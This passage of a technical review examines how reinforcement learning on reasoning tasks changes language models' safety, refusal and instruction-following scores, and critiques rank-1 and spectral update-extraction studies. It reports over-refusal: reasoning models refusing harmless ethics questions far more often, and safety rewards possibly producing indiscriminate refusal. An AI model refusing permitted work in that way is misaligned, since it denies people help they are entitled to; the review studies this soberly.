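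Chen and colleagues also tested whether training on the model's own text explains the difference. SFT on correct answers that the starting model had written still caused considerable forgetting. Most of the forgetting disappeared when they had the current model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data. So the text has to come from a recent version of the model to prevent most of the forgetting.

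### An audit that finds losses

In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They compared released reasoning models with instruction-tuned ones and grouped the reasoning models by training method. The figures below are averages for the GRPO group.

| Test | Instruction-tuned | GRPO group |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity when continuing offensive text | 17.7% | 31.4% |
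| The same, with an instruction to avoid toxicity | 13.5% | 20.9% |
| Agreement with stereotypes, neutral prompt | 4.9% | 14.4% |
| Refusal to answer harmless ethics questions | 0.5% | 15.8% |
| Refusal to answer about events after training | 24.5% | 16.7% |

These changes are large, and not all of them reduce refusals. The GRPO group refused harmless ethics questions about 30 times as often, but it declined questions about events it couldn't have information about less often.

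It is less clear that RL caused them. The group contains only three models: DeepScaleR-1.5B, Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Qwen3-4B with its thinking mode on. DeepScaleR appears to be a distilled model with further RL. Consistent with that, its KL divergence from the instruction-tuned model on the audit's toxicity prompts is 346, almost the same as the 357 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Much of this distance may therefore have existed before RL began. But the audit's distilled group had a toxicity of only 20.3%, so distillation doesn't obviously explain the 31.4% either. The groups contain models of different sizes, which makes this hard to settle.

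The audit's most striking result, a fall in safety from 80% to 20% on harmful requests, comes from comparing instruction-tuned models with distilled ones. Kini and colleagues did not run that test on the GRPO group. Their work is good evidence that reasoning models can behave worse than instruction-tuned ones, but it doesn't isolate the effect of RL on refusals.

A model's safety can also fall without any change in its weights. Qwen3-8B uses the same weights whether or not it answers with a visible chain of reasoning, but Jia and colleagues found that its AttaQ score for deception was 0.90 without reasoning and 0.71 with it. If RL makes a model reason at greater length, its safety score may fall because it answers differently, even though its ability to recognise and refuse harmful requests is intact.

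### Following instructions while solving problems

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathIF, a benchmark that adds checkable instructions to math problems. Each of its 420 prompts has one, two or three constraints of the kind used in IFEval. The strict measure, hard accuracy, is the share of responses that satisfy every constraint, whether or not the solution is correct. Of the 23 reasoning models tested, Qwen3-14B scored highest, at 50.7%.

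To find the cause, Fu and colleagues used several methods to train four pretrained Qwen2.5 models on the same set of problems. For SFT, they used solutions by QwQ-32B, a stronger reasoning model. One version of RL gave a small extra reward if the model marked its reasoning as separate from its answer.

| Training | Hard accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B | Average of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 11.2% |
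| SFT | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| SFT, then RL | 7.6% | 7.8% |
| RL alone | 10.5% | 9.0% |
| RL with the format reward | 14.5% | 10.2% |

On average, SFT lowered compliance by 3.3 points and RL alone lowered it by 2.2. Adding RL after SFT made almost no further difference. The small format reward recovered about half of the compliance lost with RL alone, which suggests that some of that loss came from how the model presented its answers.

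With only 420 prompts, a score near 10% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so most of the differences for individual models are within the noise. The exception is Qwen2.5-7B, which fell 8.1 points after SFT and 5.5 after RL alone. But even its starting score was only 16%, because it was a pretrained model with little ability to follow instructions. These runs can therefore show RL weakening an already weak ability, but not what it does to the much stronger ability of an instruction-tuned model. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), which includes instruction-following among its non-mathematical tasks, also reports less harm from RL than from SFT. Models trained on mathematics with RL generalised well beyond it, while SFT models often forgot other abilities.

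Models also complied less when their reasoning was longer. This may be partly because harder problems need more reasoning and models followed fewer instructions on them. Fu and colleagues therefore lengthened the reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever a model tried to stop, and compliance still fell as they did this more often. They also continued RL on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with different limits on the length of its answers. The model had complied with 72 of the 420 prompts before this training. Afterward it complied with 80 when the limit was about 1,000 tokens, 69 at 2,000, 71 at 4,000 and 60 at about 8,000. Its average mathematics score was 28.7 with the shortest limit and 39.8 with the longest.

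Repeating the constraint at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer, raised Qwen3-32B's compliance (hard accuracy) from 43.8% to 59.3% without any further training, although the share of problems it solved fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. So in at least some of the failures, the model can follow the instruction but loses track of it over a long solution. A reminder might also help a model without reasoning training, so this result doesn't show how much of the drop in compliance after training comes from losing track of the instruction.

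### When the reward covers safety or instructions

RL readily improves both refusal and instruction-following if the reward includes them. In *Retaining by Doing*, GRPO training on IFEval-style instructions raised accuracy on held-out instructions by 18.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 17.0 for Qwen2.5 7B. On other tasks, the Llama model lost 3.4 points on average and the Qwen model lost 0.2.

Jia and colleagues did the same for safety. They gave models harmful requests and used a separate reward model to score the whole response, including the reasoning. Because the reward model is a trained network instead of a fixed check, this isn't strictly RLVR. AIR-Bench, in the table, measures how often a model refuses requests in 314 risk categories.

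| Model | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | AIME24 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.37 | 0.26 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| After SFT on safe answers | 0.76 | 0.59 | 46.9 | 47.5 |
| After RL with a safety reward | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.5 | 49.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.73 | 0.40 | 74.2 | 59.5 |
| After SFT on safe answers | 0.78 | 0.51 | 74.7 | 59.8 |
| After RL with a safety reward | 0.81 | 0.58 | 75.2 | 58.3 |

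RL did somewhat better than SFT on the same prompts, and neither harmed reasoning much. The choice of SFT data mattered more than the choice between SFT and RL. SFT on SafeChain, another collection of safe answers, lowered Qwen3-8B's AttaQ score to 0.49.

Both safety tests contain only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would do very well on them. Other researchers guard against this. *Self-ReSET* (2026) describes a reward that equals 1 only when a response is both safe and suitably helpful, and *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) also counts refusals of harmless prompts. Without such a check, part of the gain that Jia and colleagues report could come from indiscriminate refusal.

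### Effect sizes for comparison

The changes below are the baseline for judging any loss in a rank-1 model. They are in percentage points, and each comes from a complete, unedited update.

| Start and reward | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned; mathematics or code (Cho and colleagues) | Harmful answers | +0.6 to +4.0 |
| Instruction-tuned; Countdown (Chen and colleagues) | Average of five other tests | +0.3 to +0.5 |
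| Pretrained; mathematics (Cho and colleagues) | Harmful answers | −20.4 to +2.6 |
| Pretrained; mathematics (Fu and colleagues) | MathIF hard accuracy | −5.5 to −0.5 |
| Instruction-tuned; IFEval-style instructions (Chen and colleagues) | Instruction-following | +17.0 to +18.4 |
| Reasoning model; safety (Jia and colleagues) | Refusals on AIR-Bench | +18 to +40 |

RL on mathematics is expected to change an instruction-tuned model's scores by a few points at most. If the model's rank-1 version loses ten points on IFEval, the loss is therefore unlikely to come from removing something RL added. Amplifying the leading direction may have caused the damage, or that direction may already have been harmful at its trained strength, with the rest of the update cancelling the harm. RL can, however, make a pretrained model safer, as it did with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In that case the update contains an improvement,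 and it makes sense to ask which of its directions carry it.

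## What is lost when only the rank-1 component is kept?

Ye and colleagues found that models usually do worse on tests of knowledge, safety and instruction-following with only the rank-1 component of their RL update. They concluded that the rest of the update preserves these abilities and prevents the kind of forgetting that SFT causes. The losses are probably real, at about 3 or 4 points on most tests, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them, because an edit to the weights can also damage an ability the model had before RL.

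### Cutting the update back every ten steps

Ye and colleagues first asked whether the remainder is only noise. They used a procedure that they call Periodic Rank-1 Substitution:

1. Train the starting model with GRPO for ten steps.
2. Subtract the starting weights from the current ones, which gives the accumulated update.
3. Decompose the accumulated update of each matrix and keep only its strongest piece.
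4. Add that piece to the starting weights and discard everything else.
5. Train for another ten steps from there, then go back to step 2.

If Rₘ is the piece that survives round m, and Dₘ is the change that the ten training steps of that round produce, then

$$R_m=\text{strongest piece of }\left(R_{m-1}+D_m\right),\qquad R_0=0$$

The direction can therefore change slightly in each round. The model also accumulates up to ten steps of unrestricted changes between substitutions, so it is strictly a rank-1 model only at the moment of each substitution.

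They ran the procedure on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with Countdown puzzles and on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with school math word problems from GSM8K. (The paper's main text mentions only Countdown, but its experimental details list GSM8K for the Llama run.) Each update used 32 questions with eight sampled answers each, and they used the last 1,000 Countdown questions as a test set. They avoided the newer Qwen3 models because the small ones had already learned to reason by distillation from larger models, which would make it hard to tell what RLVR had added.

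In both runs, ordinary GRPO earned much higher training rewards than the version with substitution but was only slightly more accurate on the test set. Ye and colleagues call this pattern implicit reward overfitting.

### Is the discarded part overfitting?

A model overfits when it does better on its training examples than on new examples of the same kind. GRPO calculates each reward from answers the model writes before it trains on them. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so at 32 problems per update, none needs to recur until about the 230th update. Until then, the training reward is in effect a score on unseen problems, and memorised problems can't explain it. The checkpoints whose singular values Ye and colleagues plot run from step 10 to step 80, which suggests that the runs may not have reached the 230th update.

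The two curves could also diverge because they measure different things. Each substitution removes most of the recent update, so the reward probably dips and then recovers over the next few steps. Those dips would lower the average training reward but wouldn't show up in a test at the end of a round. The reward may also include partial credit for well-formed answers, while test accuracy does not. Ye and colleagues could have separated these explanations from overfitting by scoring both final models on training and test problems under identical conditions.

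They also suggest that substitution filters out noise and so counteracts RL's tendency to narrow the range of a model's answers. Their evidence is ordinary test accuracy, but pass@k would measure this effect directly.

*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that the directions beyond the first mainly represent overfitting. The study examined how different ways of weighting correct and wrong answers in RL change a model's output head, the matrix that turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token. The change began with one dominant direction under every method. It gradually spread to other directions when training weighted successes and failures equally or favoured successes, but stayed almost rank-1 when training concentrated on suppressing failures. The runs that stayed almost rank-1 improved quickly at first, but ended with lower pass@100 and lower accuracy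 on the AIME 2024 and 2025 exams. If the other directions mainly represented overfitting, we would expect these runs to generalise better. The study doesn't directly test keeping only the rank-1 component of an update, because the weighting of answers also differed between the runs, and the finding covers only one matrix.

### A safety test without refusals

Ye and colleagues then tested the models from both runs on the first 10,000 questions of the English version of SafetyBench. The models trained with substitution scored clearly lower than those trained with ordinary GRPO. SafetyBench, which Zhang, Lei and colleagues published in 2024, contains 11,435 multiple-choice questions about offensive language, bias, physical and mental health, illegal activities, ethics, and privacy and property.

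SafetyBench measures whether a model can pick the safe answer, not whether it refuses harmful requests. A refusal could lower the score, because the model hasn't chosen an option. The fall in scores is evidence that the edited models became worse at identifying safe behaviour, or at answering multiple-choice questions in general. It doesn't show that they became more willing to help with harmful requests.

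The substitution experiment also favours reasoning over safety. After each edit, the model trains for ten more steps with a reward for correct solutions, so it can relearn the problem-solving skill it has just lost. The reward does nothing to restore its knowledge of safety, so only reasoning would recover even if each edit damaged both abilities equally.

Ye and colleagues rescale the rank-1 component when they define a rank-1 model, but they don't say whether they did so at every substitution, which affects how the lower SafetyBench scores can be interpreted. Suppose each round of ten steps produces an update of size 1, with 0.2 of it along the same leading direction and the rest scattered. After eight rounds without rescaling, the model has moved 1.6 units along that direction, as it would in ordinary training. With rescaling at every round, it has moved about 3.8 units, more than twice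 as far, and the excess may have caused the lower scores. If they didn't rescale, amplification can't be the cause, and the case that the discarded remainder has some protective effect becomes stronger.

### One extraction after training

Repeated edits during training might themselves have harmed the models, so Ye and colleagues took five finished models, extracted the rank-1 component once from each, and added it to the corresponding starting model. The table gives the scores of each finished model and its rank-1 version, with the change in brackets. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version that requires more reasoning.

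| Model | IFEval | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-R1 | 78.2 → 74.6 (−3.5) | 74.3 → 71.2 (−3.1) | 52.9 → 49.6 (−3.4) | 77.4 → 73.2 (−4.2) |
| DeepMath-Zero-7B | 38.7 → 31.6 (−7.2) | 78.0 → 74.8 (−3.1) | 60.1 → 57.2 (−2.8) | 82.3 → 78.5 (−3.8) |
| Qwen2.5-32B-DAPO | 53.4 → 46.7 (−6.6) | 86.5 → 83.4 (−3.1) | 68.3 → 64.5 (−3.8) | 86.6 → 82.2 (−4.5) |
| Qwen3-8B-DAPO-Math | 52.0 → 55.0 (+3.0) | 76.6 → 73.9 (−2.6) | 62.4 → 58.9 (−3.5) | 54.9 → 51.1 (−3.8) |
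| Llama3.1-8B-Thinking-R1 | 60.9 → 57.7 (−3.2) | 61.5 → 67.8 (+6.3) | 35.4 → 41.9 (+6.5) | 45.2 → 66.1 (+20.9) |

Ye and colleagues describe the four Qwen-based models as trained only by RLVR. All four lost between 3.8 and 4.5 points on SafetyBench. Three of them lost between 3.5 and 7.2 points on IFEval, while the fourth, Qwen3-8B-DAPO-Math, gained 3.0.

The losses are unlikely to be due to chance. Ye and colleagues report each score with a margin of about one or two points but don't explain what the margin means. If the margins are standard errors, most of the individual SafetyBench losses are about two standard errors or less, but the average of the four losses is about four standard errors. The four MMLU losses are also within about half a point of one another. Independent errors of that size would usually spread them further apart, so the margins probably overstate the uncertainty in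 these comparisons.

On average, the four models lost 3.0 points on MMLU, 3.4 on MMLU-Pro and 4.1 on SafetyBench. The extra point on SafetyBench is well within the noise, and the similar losses suggest general damage rather than the removal of something specific to safety. All three are mostly multiple-choice tests that require the model to read a question, recall relevant facts and select an answer, so getting slightly worse at any of these steps would lower all three scores. Sampling may have increased the losses, because Ye and colleagues generated answers at a temperature of 0.9 or more. At such temperatures a model often chooses tokens other than the most probable one, so an edit that slightly reduces the probability of the right option lowers the score more than it would if the model always gave its most probable answer.

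The IFEval results are less uniform. The largest loss is for DeepMath-Zero-7B, which was trained with an unusual chat template, the fixed layout of markers that separates a user's message from the model's reply. Ye and colleagues attribute its low starting score of 38.7 to this mismatch, so its loss of 7.2 points may partly reflect difficulty with an unfamiliar layout. The 32-billion-weight model's loss of 6.6 points is the clearest in the table, at about six times its margin, and is more than twice that model's loss on MMLU. General damage doesn't obviously explain this difference, though it need not lower every test score by the same number of points. A slightly impaired model has more opportunities to fail in a long answer with several constraints than in a single choice among options.

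The table has no mathematics benchmark, although the argument depends on a contrast between mathematics and everything else. Cai and colleagues showed that rank-1 models keep their mathematical ability, and one of the models they tested, DAPO-Qwen-32B, appears to be the 32-billion-weight model in the table. For the other rows, the claim that reasoning survived while other abilities declined relies on results from different models.

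### The ability was there before RL

Ye and colleagues say that the remainder of the update "maintains" safety and knowledge, which could mean two things. The remainder could carry these abilities, so that the model lacks them without it, or it could only avoid or offset damage to abilities already in the starting weights. The abilities would be located in the remainder only in the first case.

We need the starting model's score to separate the two cases. The paper's table includes Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is probably the starting model of Qwen2.5-7B-R1, though Ye and colleagues don't say so. CaptainHPY's page for a public model called *Qwen2.5-7B-R1* says it was built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. If Ye and colleagues used CaptainHPY's model, the scores are as follows.

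| Test | Starting model | After full training | Rank-1 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 78.66 | 78.18 | 74.64 |
| MMLU | 74.64 | 74.29 | 71.15 |
| MMLU-Pro | 45.01 | 52.93 | 49.57 |
| SafetyBench | 78.34 | 77.41 | 73.22 |

Full training left scores on IFEval, MMLU and SafetyBench within a point of where they started. The model scores 78.66 on IFEval before any update, so its ability to follow instructions can't come from the remainder. Adding only the amplified rank-1 component lowers that score by four points, a drop that keeping the remainder might have limited.

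A rough calculation shows how small that protective effect could be. Suppose that the effects on the score add up and are proportional to strength. Let x be the effect of the rank-1 component at its trained strength, y the effect of the remainder, and k the factor by which rescaling amplifies the rank-1 component. Full training changed IFEval by −0.48 points and the rank-1 model is 4.02 points below the starting model, so

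$$x+y=-0.48,\qquad kx=-4.02\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad y=-0.48+\frac{4.02}{k}$$

Without amplification (k = 1), the remainder would be worth 3.5 points, as Ye and colleagues' interpretation requires. With k at about 5.2, the average that Cai and colleagues' figures imply for their DAPO run, it is worth only 0.3.

The factor was probably larger than that in this model. In one matrix of its first layer, the second to seventh singular values of the update are all about 64% of the first. If the rest of the roughly 3,600 values decline linearly from there to zero, the whole update is about 22 times as large as its rank-1 component. With k = 22, the remainder's contribution to IFEval would be −0.3 points. The same calculation for SafetyBench gives +0.1 points at k = 5.2 and −0.7 at k = 22. Real scores don't change in proportion to the weights, and a small weight change often has no visible effect,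 so the leading direction at its trained strength may do even less harm, which would leave the remainder even less to offset.

Among the tests in this group, training improved only the MMLU-Pro score, which rose by 7.9 points. The rank-1 model kept 4.6 of those points, or 58%, a smaller share than Cai and colleagues found for mathematics. But the MMLU scores suggest that the edit lowers scores by about three points on any test of this kind. If so, the rank-1 model may have kept almost all of the reasoning gain, with general damage hiding part of it.

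The other rows are harder to interpret because the table omits their starting models. The "Zero" in DeepMath-Zero-7B usually means that RL was applied directly to a pretrained model, and DAPO also started from a pretrained model, with 32 billion weights. Such models have little training in following instructions, so RL may have taught them some of this skill, perhaps just by rewarding answers in the right format. In that case, the remainder could really carry an ability. Checking this would require IFEval scores for the pretrained models and for a model with only the remainder.

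The 3.0-point gain for Qwen3-8B-DAPO-Math is about one and a half times its combined margin, so it could be chance. If the gain is real, the full update had weakened instruction-following in that model, and keeping only the rank-1 component restored some of it.

### The Llama model

When Ye and colleagues replaced Llama3.1-8B-Thinking-R1's update with its rank-1 component, the model gained 20.9 points on SafetyBench and more than six points on each knowledge test. They say the model avoids degradation, but its IFEval score fell by 3.2 points.

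Ye and colleagues attribute the exception to how the model was trained. Its developer trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in three stages: SFT on a first set of worked solutions (a "cold start"), then GRPO, then SFT on another model's written reasoning. Since SFT changes the weights much more than RL does, they argue that the rank-1 component of the combined update contains other knowledge as well as reasoning ability. They suggest that extraction may reduce forgetting in such models but can't guarantee that reasoning survives.

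A simpler explanation is that the SFT stages damaged knowledge that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct already had, and discarding most of the update restored it. In that case, the rank-1 component need not contain any knowledge about safety. The finished model's low SafetyBench score of 45.2 suggests serious damage, or at least frequent failure to answer in the expected form. Scoring Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the same test would help decide between the explanations, because a score of around 66 or higher would leave no improvement to attribute to the rank-1 component.

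The Llama result also counts against the general claim that remainders protect old abilities. Removing this model's remainder raised three of the four scores, so the remainder evidently did harm. Whether a remainder helps or hurts seems to depend on the training that produced it.

Training history may not separate the Llama model, the exception, from the others as cleanly as Ye and colleagues believe. They call it the only model in their table that wasn't trained with RLVR alone. But according to CaptainHPY, Qwen2.5-7B-R1 was also trained on cold-start data before RL. If that is the checkpoint in the table, then a model that had some SFT lost points like the others, and the amount or kind of SFT would have to explain the difference.

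In Cai and colleagues' experiments, the rescaled leading direction of an SFT update almost completely destroyed a model's mathematical ability, yet the Llama rank-1 model still scores 67.8 on MMLU. This may be because Llama's total update was much smaller than their SFT update, which would make the amplified direction less destructive. Measuring the update sizes for the five models would show whether this is right, and the sizes might also predict how many points each model loses.

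### Experiments that would settle it

Ye and colleagues compared the full update with an amplified rank-1 component, so their experiment can't separate the effect of dropping the rest of the update from the effect of the amplification. Testing more models could separate the two. Each entry in the table is the score that an explanation predicts for an ability such as instruction-following, relative to the fully trained model's score.

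| Model to test | The remainder carries the ability | The remainder offsets harm from the leading direction | Amplification causes the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Lower | About the same | About the same |
| Starting model plus the rank-1 component at trained strength | Lower | Lower | About the same |
| Starting model plus the remainder alone | About the same | The same or higher | About the same |
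| Full update with its rank-1 component amplified | About the same | Lower | Lower |

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct provides the first-row score for Qwen2.5-7B-R1, and it scores about the same as the fully trained model. This counts against the idea that the remainder carries the ability, at least in that model. The other two explanations remain open, and the second-row score would distinguish between them. If the rank-1 component lowers the IFEval score even at its trained strength, the rest of the update must compensate, and Ye and colleagues would be right that the remainder protects the model.

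Two comparisons with random changes would also help. Adding a random direction of the same size as the leading one to each matrix would show whether any change that large causes the loss. Keeping the rank-1 component at its trained strength and replacing the remainder with noise of equal size would show whether the remainder's particular contents matter. None of these tests requires new training, because all the models can be built by adding and subtracting weights, given the starting and finished checkpoints.

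Refusals need a separate test with actual harmful requests. A rank-1 model could easily lose four points on SafetyBench and still refuse as reliably as before, or keep its score and refuse much less.

### What other work adds

Cai and colleagues propose that the low-rank structure of RL updates may explain why RL forgets so little, whereas Ye and colleagues credit the rest of the update, outside the rank-1 component. If Cai and colleagues are right, a rank-1 model should forget less than the fully trained one, but the table shows that it usually forgets more. This is some evidence against their suggestion, though amplification weakens it in the same way that it weakens Ye and colleagues' conclusion. Neither team reports scores on other abilities for a rank-1 component at its trained strength. Junfeng Fang is an author of both papers, so the teams aren't fully independent.

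According to one sentence in the paper's conclusion, the rank-1 component preserves safety, knowledge and instruction-following. That sentence is almost certainly a slip, because in the abstract, the experiments and the rest of the argument, the other components preserve them.

No other team appears to have repeated the extraction experiment. Wei and colleagues also recovered most of the gain from RLVR with a single direction, but it was a direction of the training path, and their evidence concerned mathematics. *Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging* (2026) uses a different extraction method, projecting an update onto the starting model's singular directions.

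Despite these objections, the results suggest that replacing an RL update with a single amplified direction per matrix tends to lower a model's scores by a few points on abilities that the reward didn't cover, even when its mathematics is unaffected. A developer who wanted to use a rank-1 model in place of the fully trained one would need to test those abilities separately. Ye and colleagues draw a similar lesson when they reject periodic substitution as a way of improving RLVR. The stronger claim, that safety and instruction-following sit in the discarded part of the update, remains unproven, and the one row with a likely starting model is evidence against it.

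## Does instruction-following survive when more directions are kept?

OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, a 32-billion-weight model, retained almost all of its instruction-following ability when researchers kept about fifty directions per matrix, instead of one, at their trained strength. They used Subspace-Aligned Rewiring (SAR), which Zhilong Zhang, Hongli Yu and colleagues introduced in *Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging*. The model had gone through RL on mathematics, code, instructions and chat together. It scored 92.42% on IFEval before the edit and 92.05% after. Its starting model scored 81% or 82%, so the kept directions preserved nearly all of the gain from RL.

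### How SAR cuts an update

SAR edits only the attention and feed-forward matrices, and leaves the rest of the model as it was before RL. For each matrix, it works as follows:

1. Decompose the starting matrix, W₀ = UΣVᵀ.
2. Subtract W₀ from the trained matrix, which gives ΔW.
3. Keep the k strongest pieces of ΔW and call their sum ΔWₖ.
4. Express ΔWₖ in terms of the starting matrix's singular directions, which gives M = UᵀΔWₖV.
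5. Add UMVᵀ to W₀.

Unlike rank-1 extraction, SAR involves no rescaling. The edited matrix is U(Σ + M)Vᵀ, and Zhang and colleagues call M the rewiring matrix. A case with two directions shows why:

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M=\begin{pmatrix}0.3&0\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma+M=\begin{pmatrix}3.3&0\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Before the edit, a unit input along v₁ moves the output only along u₁, by 3 units. After the edit, it moves the output 3.3 units along u₁ and 0.5 along u₂. The edit's diagonal entry of 0.3 strengthens the existing connection from v₁ to u₁, and its off-diagonal entry of 0.5 creates a new one from v₁ to u₂.

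Zhang and colleagues suggest that RL improves reasoning mainly by creating new connections between directions. In their illustration, one direction detects the side lengths of a triangle, another detects an angle, and after RL both activate a third direction that represents the area formula. The example is an analogy, and they didn't locate such directions in a model. Off-diagonal entries in M aren't by themselves evidence for new connections either. If M is 1536 × 1536, only 1,536 of its 2.4 million entries are on the diagonal, so almost any update would appear to create connections.

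### What the projection removes

Steps 4 and 5 project the update onto the starting matrix's singular directions. Their effect depends on how many of those directions U and V contain, and the paper is inconsistent about this. The algorithm calculates only the top k, but the formal definition uses all of them. If W₀ is square and U and V contain every direction, UUᵀ and VVᵀ are identity matrices, so

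$$U\,(U^{\top}\Delta W_k V)\,V^{\top}=\Delta W_k$$

and the projection removes nothing. In the example above, the two directions on each side span the whole plane, so they can express any 2 × 2 update. If U and V contained only the first direction, the 0.3 would survive and the new connection would disappear.

The reported sizes suggest that Zhang and colleagues used all the directions. Their smallest model, DeepScaleR, has 196 edited matrices, and a 1% cut keeps 15 directions in most of them. If U and V kept only those 15 directions, the rewiring matrices would be 15 × 15 and hold about 44,000 numbers in total. The paper reports 9.0 million, which is the count for 196 matrices of size 1536 × 1536 and rank 15, each stored as two thin factors (196 × 2 × 15 × 1536).

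On this reading, SAR is plain truncation for square matrices. For rectangular ones, it also removes the part of the update that acts on inputs W₀ maps to zero or produces outputs W₀ can't. The outputs of a feed-forward matrix with 1,536 inputs and 8,960 outputs span at most a 1,536-dimensional subspace, and SAR restricts the update's outputs to that subspace.

This would also explain how SAR can work even though, as Zhu and colleagues argued, RL updates mostly avoid the strongest directions of the starting matrix. *GCPO* (2026) describes the same tendency and reports that deliberately increasing the overlap with those directions lowers accuracy. Projecting an update onto only the strongest 1% of directions would therefore remove most of the update, and probably most of the reasoning gain. Projecting it onto all the directions keeps the parts that lie along weak directions as well as strong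 ones.

### How many directions reasoning needs

Zhang and colleagues tried several values of k for four models and reported the smallest k that matched full RL on AIME within the noise of the test. Each score in the table is an average over 32 answers per problem, and the shares of the gain are calculated from these scores.

| Trained model | Starting model | Directions kept | AIME24: start, full RL, SAR | Gain kept | AIME25: start, full RL, SAR | Gain kept |
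|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | Distilled | 1% | 31.67, 40.31, 40.21 | 99% | 23.96, 29.58, 28.96 | 89% |
| Polaris, 4B | Post-trained | 10% | 72.50, 78.75, 78.02 | 88% | 63.44, 75.21, 72.21 | 75% |
| OLMo-3.1-Think, 32B | Post-trained | 1% | 74.48, 79.56, 78.88 | 87% | 70.83, 75.76, 75.12 | 87% |
| OLMo-3.1-RL-Zero-Math, 7B | Pretrained | 30% | 22.08, 50.21, 49.02 | 96% | 19.58, 36.88, 36.56 | 98% |

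According to the abstract, SAR preserves over 99% of performance, but that figure is again a share of the total score. SAR kept between 75% and 99% of the gain.

The model that started from a pretrained checkpoint needed 30% of its directions, or about 1,200 in a matrix with 4,096. Zhang and colleagues infer that RL has to change more when the starting model isn't yet specialised for reasoning. But the model that needed 30% also had by far the largest gain, which could be the reason instead.

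Cai and colleagues needed only one direction per matrix even when RL began from a pretrained model, but they amplified it about fivefold. SAR leaves the directions it keeps at their trained strength, so the rank it requires is a better guide to how widely the reasoning improvement is spread across directions in the trained model. That rank is 30%, which is a fairly wide spread.

The starting model also seems to matter when experimenters do rescale. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) kept the top 1% of directions from on-policy distillation of an R1-distilled Qwen model and rescaled them to the size of the full update. The edited model recovered 120% of the gain on AIME24 and 115% on AIME25, but the same edit substantially degraded an SFT model. Cai and colleagues had found the top 1% insufficient for on-policy distillation, but their run started from a pretrained model.

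### Where SAR recovers less

Zhang and colleagues describe three kinds of training for which SAR works less well. The first is very long RL. JustRL, a 1.5-billion-weight model trained for over 4,000 steps, scored about 52% on AIME24, and SAR reduced this to about 43%. If JustRL began from the same distilled model as DeepScaleR, SAR kept just over half of JustRL's gain from RL.

The second is RL on code that starts directly from a pretrained model. Such a model must also learn to format programs and handle their input and output, which may require changes outside its existing directions. The paper's example is DeepCoder, but elsewhere it lists DeepCoder's starting model as distilled, so DeepCoder doesn't fit the description. X-Coder, which had SFT on code before RL, recovered its full performance.

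The third explanation is PPO training, which uses a second network (the critic). Zhang and colleagues think its denser feedback moves the weights further, but they give no scores for this case. Cai and colleagues included a PPO-trained model in their main rank-1 experiments, so PPO may not be an obstacle in itself. In all three explanations, RL changes the model more than usual. Plotting the share of the gain kept against the size of the update would test this.

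### Is the projection necessary?

Truncation alone preserves most of the benefit. On AIME24, the top 1% of DeepScaleR's update gave similar average accuracy with and without the projection. On AIME25, truncation alone scored 75.50% for the 32-billion-weight OLMo model, slightly better than SAR's 75.16%.

Other controls changed the projection or the rewiring matrix. The scores below are for DeepScaleR on AIME24.

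| Version | Average accuracy | Solved within 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.67% | 80.00% |
| Full RL | 40.31% | 76.67% |
| SAR, 1% | 40.21% | 76.67% |
| Random projection | 36.67% | 80.00% |
| Only the diagonal of M | 30.73% | 80.00% |
| M without its diagonal | 38.54% | 73.33% |

The random projection kept 58% of the gain, so the starting matrix's own directions work better than arbitrary ones. This result also supports the view that the projection uses many directions, since projecting onto 15 random ones would have removed almost all of the update. The diagonal-only result is weak evidence for rewiring, because the diagonal is such a small part of a full-size M that nearly any update would fail this test.

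Zhang and colleagues claim that the projection also improves exploration, as measured by pass@k. SAR overtook full RL from k = 2 for DeepScaleR and k = 4 for OLMo. But with 256 attempts at each AIME24 problem, DeepScaleR solved 26 of the 30 problems after SAR and 25 before it. A difference of one problem is too small to mean much. The paper gives two different scores for DeepScaleR's starting model within 32 attempts, 80.00% and 76.67%, which also differ by one problem.

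The curves crossing at such small k is better evidence, but this may only reflect the size of SAR's update. SAR adds a smaller update than full RL does, which leaves the model closer to its starting point, and DeepScaleR's starting model solved slightly more problems within 32 attempts than the RL-trained one did. Shrinking the full update by a few per cent and measuring pass@k again would show whether the choice of directions matters here.

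### A learned gain in instruction-following

The IFEval result is informative because RL had improved instruction-following. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on these models, 30,186 of the 104,869 RL prompts included up to five checkable constraints. A response earned a reward of 1 if it met all of them and 0 otherwise. RL started from a model already trained with SFT and DPO and ran for 2,300 steps.

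| Test | Starting model | Full RL | SAR, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 80.6% or 82.3% | 92.42% | 92.05% |
| AIME24 | 74.48% | 79.56% | 78.88% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 64.81% | 67.61% | 69.09% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | not given | 64.30% | 65.25% |

Two tables in *Olmo 3* give different starting IFEval scores. *Olmo 3* also reports 93.8% for the trained model, slightly above the figure from Zhang and colleagues, so the two evaluations are comparable but not identical. Based on the lower trained score, RL added 10 to 12 points, and SAR kept about 96% of that gain. If SAR had only preserved the starting model's performance, the score would have been 81% or 82%.

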